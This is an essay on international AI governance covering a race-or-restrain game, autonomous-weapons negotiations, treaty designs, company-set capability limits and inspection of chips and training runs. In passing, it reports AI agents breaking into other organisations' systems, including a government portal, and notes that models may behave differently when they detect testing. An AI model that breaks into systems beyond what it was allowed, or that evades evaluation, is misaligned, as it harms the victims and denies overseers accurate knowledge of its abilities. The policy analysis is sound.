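The clearest sign that a description changed a government's decision came in May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models after David Sacks warned him about losing the lead to China. But Sacks was a trusted former adviser, and the same warning from a stranger might have had no effect. The warning also weakened the order but did not stop it.

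Other evidence suggests that governments' policies do not simply follow their leaders' rhetoric. Trump calls the fears about AI a hoax, but his administration has endorsed independent audits and discussed incident notifications with China. China did not join the September call for mandatory testing, even though Xi speaks of losing control of AI.

Public opinion has not determined policy either. Lundgren and Tallberg find that the EU's approach is the closest to what people want and the American approach is the furthest from it, including from what Americans want. In their survey, people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation. Politicians mostly come from that group and listen to it, which may partly explain the gap between opinion and policy. They can also easily ignore an issue that only 6% of voters rank near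 the top.

Events may influence what people and governments support more than wording does. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where opinion about regulation has shifted sharply after prominent accidents. The Trump administration changed its attitude towards outside auditors after AI agents carried out break-ins over the summer and AI companies' own staff gave public warnings in September. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, or whether officials would have taken the warnings seriously without the break-ins.

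## Which international agreements are possible while governments disagree?

Governments that disagree about AI could still agree to report incidents, compare test results and keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Limiting how powerful AI becomes would be much harder, because the United States and China would need similar views of the danger and a way to check each other's compliance.

### A worked example: race or restrain?

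The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to build more powerful AI or to restrain their developers.

- If both restrain, each gets 6.
- If both race, each gets 5 from the technology, but there is a chance p of a shared catastrophe that costs each of them 100. Each can therefore expect 5 − 100p.
- If only one races, the chance of catastrophe halves. The racer gets 10 for winning and can expect 10 − 50p. The other gets only the risk, or −50p.

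| p | Payoffs if the other state restrains | Payoffs if the other state races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race 9, restrain 6 | Race 3, restrain −1 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 9% | Race 5.5, restrain 6 | Race −4, restrain −4.5 | Do the same as the other |
| 12% | Race 4, restrain 6 | Race −7, restrain −6 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

At 2%, both states race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used the same term for military AI. Each state gains by breaking a promise to restrain, so an agreement would need inspections or penalties. At 9%, neither state wants to race alone, and each should restrain if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so, so reassurance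 might be enough. At 12%, both would restrain without a treaty.

Suppose A believes the chance is 2% and B believes it is 12%. A races and B restrains. A expects 9, more than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. B expects −6, but it can't credibly threaten to race because it would expect −7 from doing so. The more worried state therefore has very little bargaining power.

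If B's estimate is right, A is also making a mistake, because racing alone gives A 4 on average. Evidence that convinced A of B's estimate would lead both states to hold back without a treaty. Shared beliefs are not always enough, though, since two states that both put the risk at 2% will both race. B could also offer A a trade concession in exchange for stopping. Mutual restraint would improve B's position by 12 and worsen A's by only 3 by A's own estimate, so such a deal could leave both better off.

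The model leaves out a lot. Companies make many of the decisions, there are more than two states, and a state can restrain its developers a little. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later, which sometimes makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. They can't always see what others are doing, and nobody knows p. The size of the loss from a catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, restraint would be best at any p above 1%.

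### The talks on autonomous weapons

The long negotiation over lethal autonomous weapons is the closest thing to a real test. It began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties did agree in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons came into wide use, but armies had much less to lose by giving up those lasers than they would by giving up autonomous weapons.

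The United States and Russia were among a handful of countries that held up the talks in 2018, according to Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018). The CCW's 2021 review conference also failed to start negotiations and agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, Computer Weekly reported. In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, said they would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported.

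Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where the military powers have no veto. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the first vote, in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every member state. The later vote counts come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

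| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

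The resolutions became more demanding, but support for them barely changed. The 2023 resolution was mainly a request for states' views, while the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. The United States supported the first resolution but opposed the last two. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

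Russia said in 2023 that the Assembly's resolution would undermine the work in Geneva. But in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, Stop Killer Robots suspects that some states like long talks in Geneva because they keep the subject out of the Assembly. Russia's later conduct in Geneva makes that suspicion fairly convincing.

The expert group's report of September 2026 restricts weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. But after objections from Russia, the United States and some others, it no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Without a requirement that weapons be predictable, an officer could approve using one without knowing what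 it is likely to attack. By the time of the report, 76 states wanted negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### Who blocked what in November 2026?

The review conference opened on 16 November. Its chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding text. Britain, Germany and France preferred to negotiate before deciding whether the result would be binding, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had also proposed negotiations on rules. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year.

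Russia stopped the conference from adopting an agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners thought Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says a group of experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

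That is close to what Britain, Germany and France proposed. The United States gave up its five-year timetable and its demand that the text be non-binding from the outset, but the parties have promised only to "elaborate" an instrument, and any of them can still reject it in 2028. The delay also gives autonomous weapons more time to spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that they may spread much faster than nuclear weapons because criminals and armed groups can buy or even build some of them.

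The United States, Russia and Israel say existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. That law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. The ICRC replies that the law doesn't adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to limit the rest. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only things that are military by nature, such as a tank, and not a house that soldiers happen to be using.

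The desire for military advantage probably explains more of the opposition than the legal argument does. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the Trump administration promises that the United States will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Russia is using drones in a war and has little reason to accept limits on them before the war ends.

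Governments may refuse to sign even a non-binding agreement. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a voluntary declaration on human control and risk assessment, according to BTW Media. The United States and China were among those that refused.

Frontier AI may be easier to regulate than autonomous weapons for two reasons. An army that uses a drone mostly endangers its enemies, while a country that loses control of an advanced model also endangers itself. Training such a model also takes a large, visible installation, whereas a software update can make a drone stop waiting for an operator's approval. But frontier AI is worth far more money and may bring a larger military advantage.

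### Six designs for an agreement on advanced AI

| Design | Members | Main duties | How to check | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global treaty | Nearly all states | Licences and limits for the most dangerous AI | An agency with access to developers and data centres | Poor while the United States refuses |
| Red lines | As many states as possible | Bans on a few uses or abilities | Depends on the ban; abilities need testing | Fair for a few uses, poor for abilities |
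| Coalition without the great powers | Europe, Britain, Canada, Japan and others | Tests as a condition of selling AI to their citizens | National regulators | Fair, if members accept the risk of American retaliation |
| US-China deal | Two states | Warnings of incidents, perhaps limits later | Satellites and intelligence, then inspections | Good for warnings, poor for limits |
| Incident reporting and shared testing | Any willing states and developers | Prompt reports and comparable tests | Auditors, whistleblowers and victims | Best |
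| Limits among companies | Frontier developers | A halt at agreed levels until safeguards are ready | Shared measurements and outside auditors | Possible, but unlikely to include every rival |

Governments could agree on a global AI treaty in stages. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but it created a process for adding them, and two years later the Montreal Protocol did so. An AI treaty could likewise begin with definitions and a duty to share information. It would not need consensus either. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference in New York, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. A group of states can also leave the UN's process and write its own treaty, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. After talks on autonomous weapons failed in 2021, UNA-UK compared the situation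 with the conditions that led to those two treaties.

Both routes get around a veto, but neither binds a state that refuses to join. That would be a bigger problem for frontier AI than it was for landmines. A landmine treaty saves lives wherever members clear their minefields, even if Russia stays out, but limits on the largest AI training projects achieve little if the two countries that run most of them don't join.

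**Red lines.** In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things AI must never do or be used to do, and to enforce it strongly. They suggested limits such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and preventing systems from copying themselves without permission. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on such a list.

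A short list of prohibitions is easier to explain and negotiate than a full system of regulation. Governments can agree that AI should not launch nuclear weapons even if their estimates of catastrophic risk differ. A government can follow that ban by not connecting a model to its nuclear forces, and it will know whether it has complied. A ban on models that can copy themselves is harder to follow, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A model may also perform differently if it detects that it is being tested, so tests can miss the ability. A ban on a capability therefore needs an earlier warning level at which work must stop, and testers who can detect when a model reaches it.

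Even bans on particular uses of AI can be difficult to agree on. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against. In its 2024 understanding with China, the United States had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covers far more equipment than that understanding, and it comes from a body where most members have no nuclear weapons and want the countries that have them to give them up.

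A coalition without the great powers would have to penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every UN member eventually did. An AI coalition could ban the sale of models that had not passed common tests. In the worked example, a penalty of just over 3 for racing alone would be enough to make A prefer mutual restraint. In practice, the ban would also hurt the coalition, because its citizens and companies would lose access to some of the best models. If only two or three countries enforced it, a developer could ignore them. Britain's planned Manchester Compact includes no such penalty.

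**A US-China deal** would need the fewest signatures and could have the most effect, since no other pair of governments controls so much computing power. The obvious first step is an agreement to warn each other about serious incidents, which the two governments have already discussed. Limits on development would be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to let the other examine its most valuable technology while American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American technology.

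There is a good nuclear precedent for an agreement to report AI incidents. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, and workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation before the Soviet announcement. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to notify others promptly about nuclear accidents that could affect them across borders. The convention took effect a month later, and the Soviet Union joined it.

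A similar rule for AI would have applied to the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal. States could begin by accepting a duty to warn another country when an AI system from their territory harms it or enters its systems without permission. They would need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, and keep technical details out of public reports until the weakness is fixed. Some companies would still hide incidents, but victims often discover break-ins themselves, and a company's silence would then be a breach of the rule as well as an embarrassment.

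Governments could test their own developers' models with the same methods and exchange the results, which might suit even the Trump administration. Governments that disagree about the danger would then have evidence they might all accept. In the worked example, such evidence could lead A to change its estimate. Shared tests alone would not stop two governments that both think the risk is small.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

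Companies could also agree on limits themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers set a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

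OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it had to choose between ten equally likely ones, so lower scores mean better predictions. Developers already calculate perplexity during training, and it changes smoothly, so they could see a limit approaching. But models have been better than people at the narrow task of predicting text for years, and someone would have to work out which score corresponds to a dangerous ability.

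Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. This is a serious problem because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems by pursuing tasks over many steps. Private tests on hacking, biology and autonomous research would measure the dangers more directly, but developers would argue over every test and have to replace the tests often.

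The disagreement about the yardstick may be easier to resolve than the question of who takes part. If only OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed a limit, their customers would have a reason to move to competitors, including Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. Competition law also generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies would probably need governments to approve the limits. A government that did so could also make them compulsory for companies that refused to join.

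### What could inspectors check?

An agreement to limit AI development has to cover something outsiders can count. Chips are the best candidate, because frontier developers need so many and so few companies can make them. Governments could require a register of who owns them. The time a chip takes to respond to messages from computers in known places could also show roughly where it is. Smugglers have already evaded American export controls, so a register would miss some chips, but it would be more likely to reveal 50,000 missing chips than 500.

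Large data centres are hard to hide. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their construction, power lines and cooling equipment. From outside, an inspector can estimate how much computing a building could do but can't tell what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

Checking a training run therefore requires some access to the computers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this without the developer handing over everything. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would log how it trained the model. An inspector could then repeat a small part of the training to check the log. The method needs changes to chips or their software, and secure sites where rivals would allow the checks. No government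 has used it to enforce a treaty.

Algorithms are much harder to inspect. A more efficient training method may be a few pages of code, and a researcher can take it to a new employer in their head. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that such improvements make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10^25 in a year and fewer than 3 × 10^24 in two. The model would be just as capable, but it would have dropped from the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill in Congress, to well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

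Kaplan's article suggests that this is already happening. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with that limit would have allowed some of the world's most capable models.

Governments could lower the computing-power threshold each year. That would work for a while, but eventually more companies and universities would be above it than inspectors could visit. Governments could also define the threshold by what a model can do, and use computing power only to decide whom to examine first. This is more sensible, though it brings back the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities.

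A cap on chips would still probably slow the discovery of better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to test new ideas. A cap would also limit how many copies of a powerful model anyone could run at once. Governments would have more time to develop safeguards, but they would have to do so before smaller projects caught up.

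### Is nuclear arms control a good model?

Guterres and several others compare AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison is most useful for showing how enemies reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, so they started with limits that each could check from outside the other's territory. Their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the two governments could not agree on inspections. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which they could count by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They did not accept extensive inspections on the ground until 1987.

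AI agreements could follow the same order, starting with warnings and satellite monitoring of data centres and adding access to computers later. The difficulty is time, because those inspections came 24 years after the test ban, and Amodei expects models equivalent to "a country of geniuses" within a year or two.

Nuclear history also shows that inspections can improve after they fail. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. After inspectors discovered how large the programme was, following the 1991 Gulf War, governments negotiated a stronger system that gives inspectors wider access and more information. An AI inspectorate would also miss some violations at first. That would be tolerable if the first undetected violation did limited damage, but nobody can promise that for the most capable systems.

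Several features of nuclear weapons do not apply to AI. Bomb fuel requires rare material and large industrial plants, and the physics involved means that making it will stay difficult, whereas AI training gets cheaper every year. Unlike a warhead, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be downloaded, and anyone who steals them can copy them perfectly. States own the warheads, while private companies own frontier models and sell them to millions of people. Inspectors learn little about how to build a missile by counting missiles, but they might learn a lot about how to build a frontier model by examining one.

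Governments also agreed about what a nuclear explosion does because they had seen the effects at Hiroshima, and no leader called the bomb a hoax. For advanced AI, the evidence consists of near misses, laboratory results and the opinions of experts who disagree, so governments are much more likely to end up like A and B in the example. The summer's break-ins may have brought their estimates a little closer, but they killed nobody and did not persuade Trump to accept binding international rules.

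Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. Love (2026) writes in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* that no nuclear-armed state is negotiating disarmament. The Trump administration says conditions are not right for disarmament and prefers bilateral talks on reducing risks. A system for warning China about dangerous AI incidents would fit that preference fairly well.
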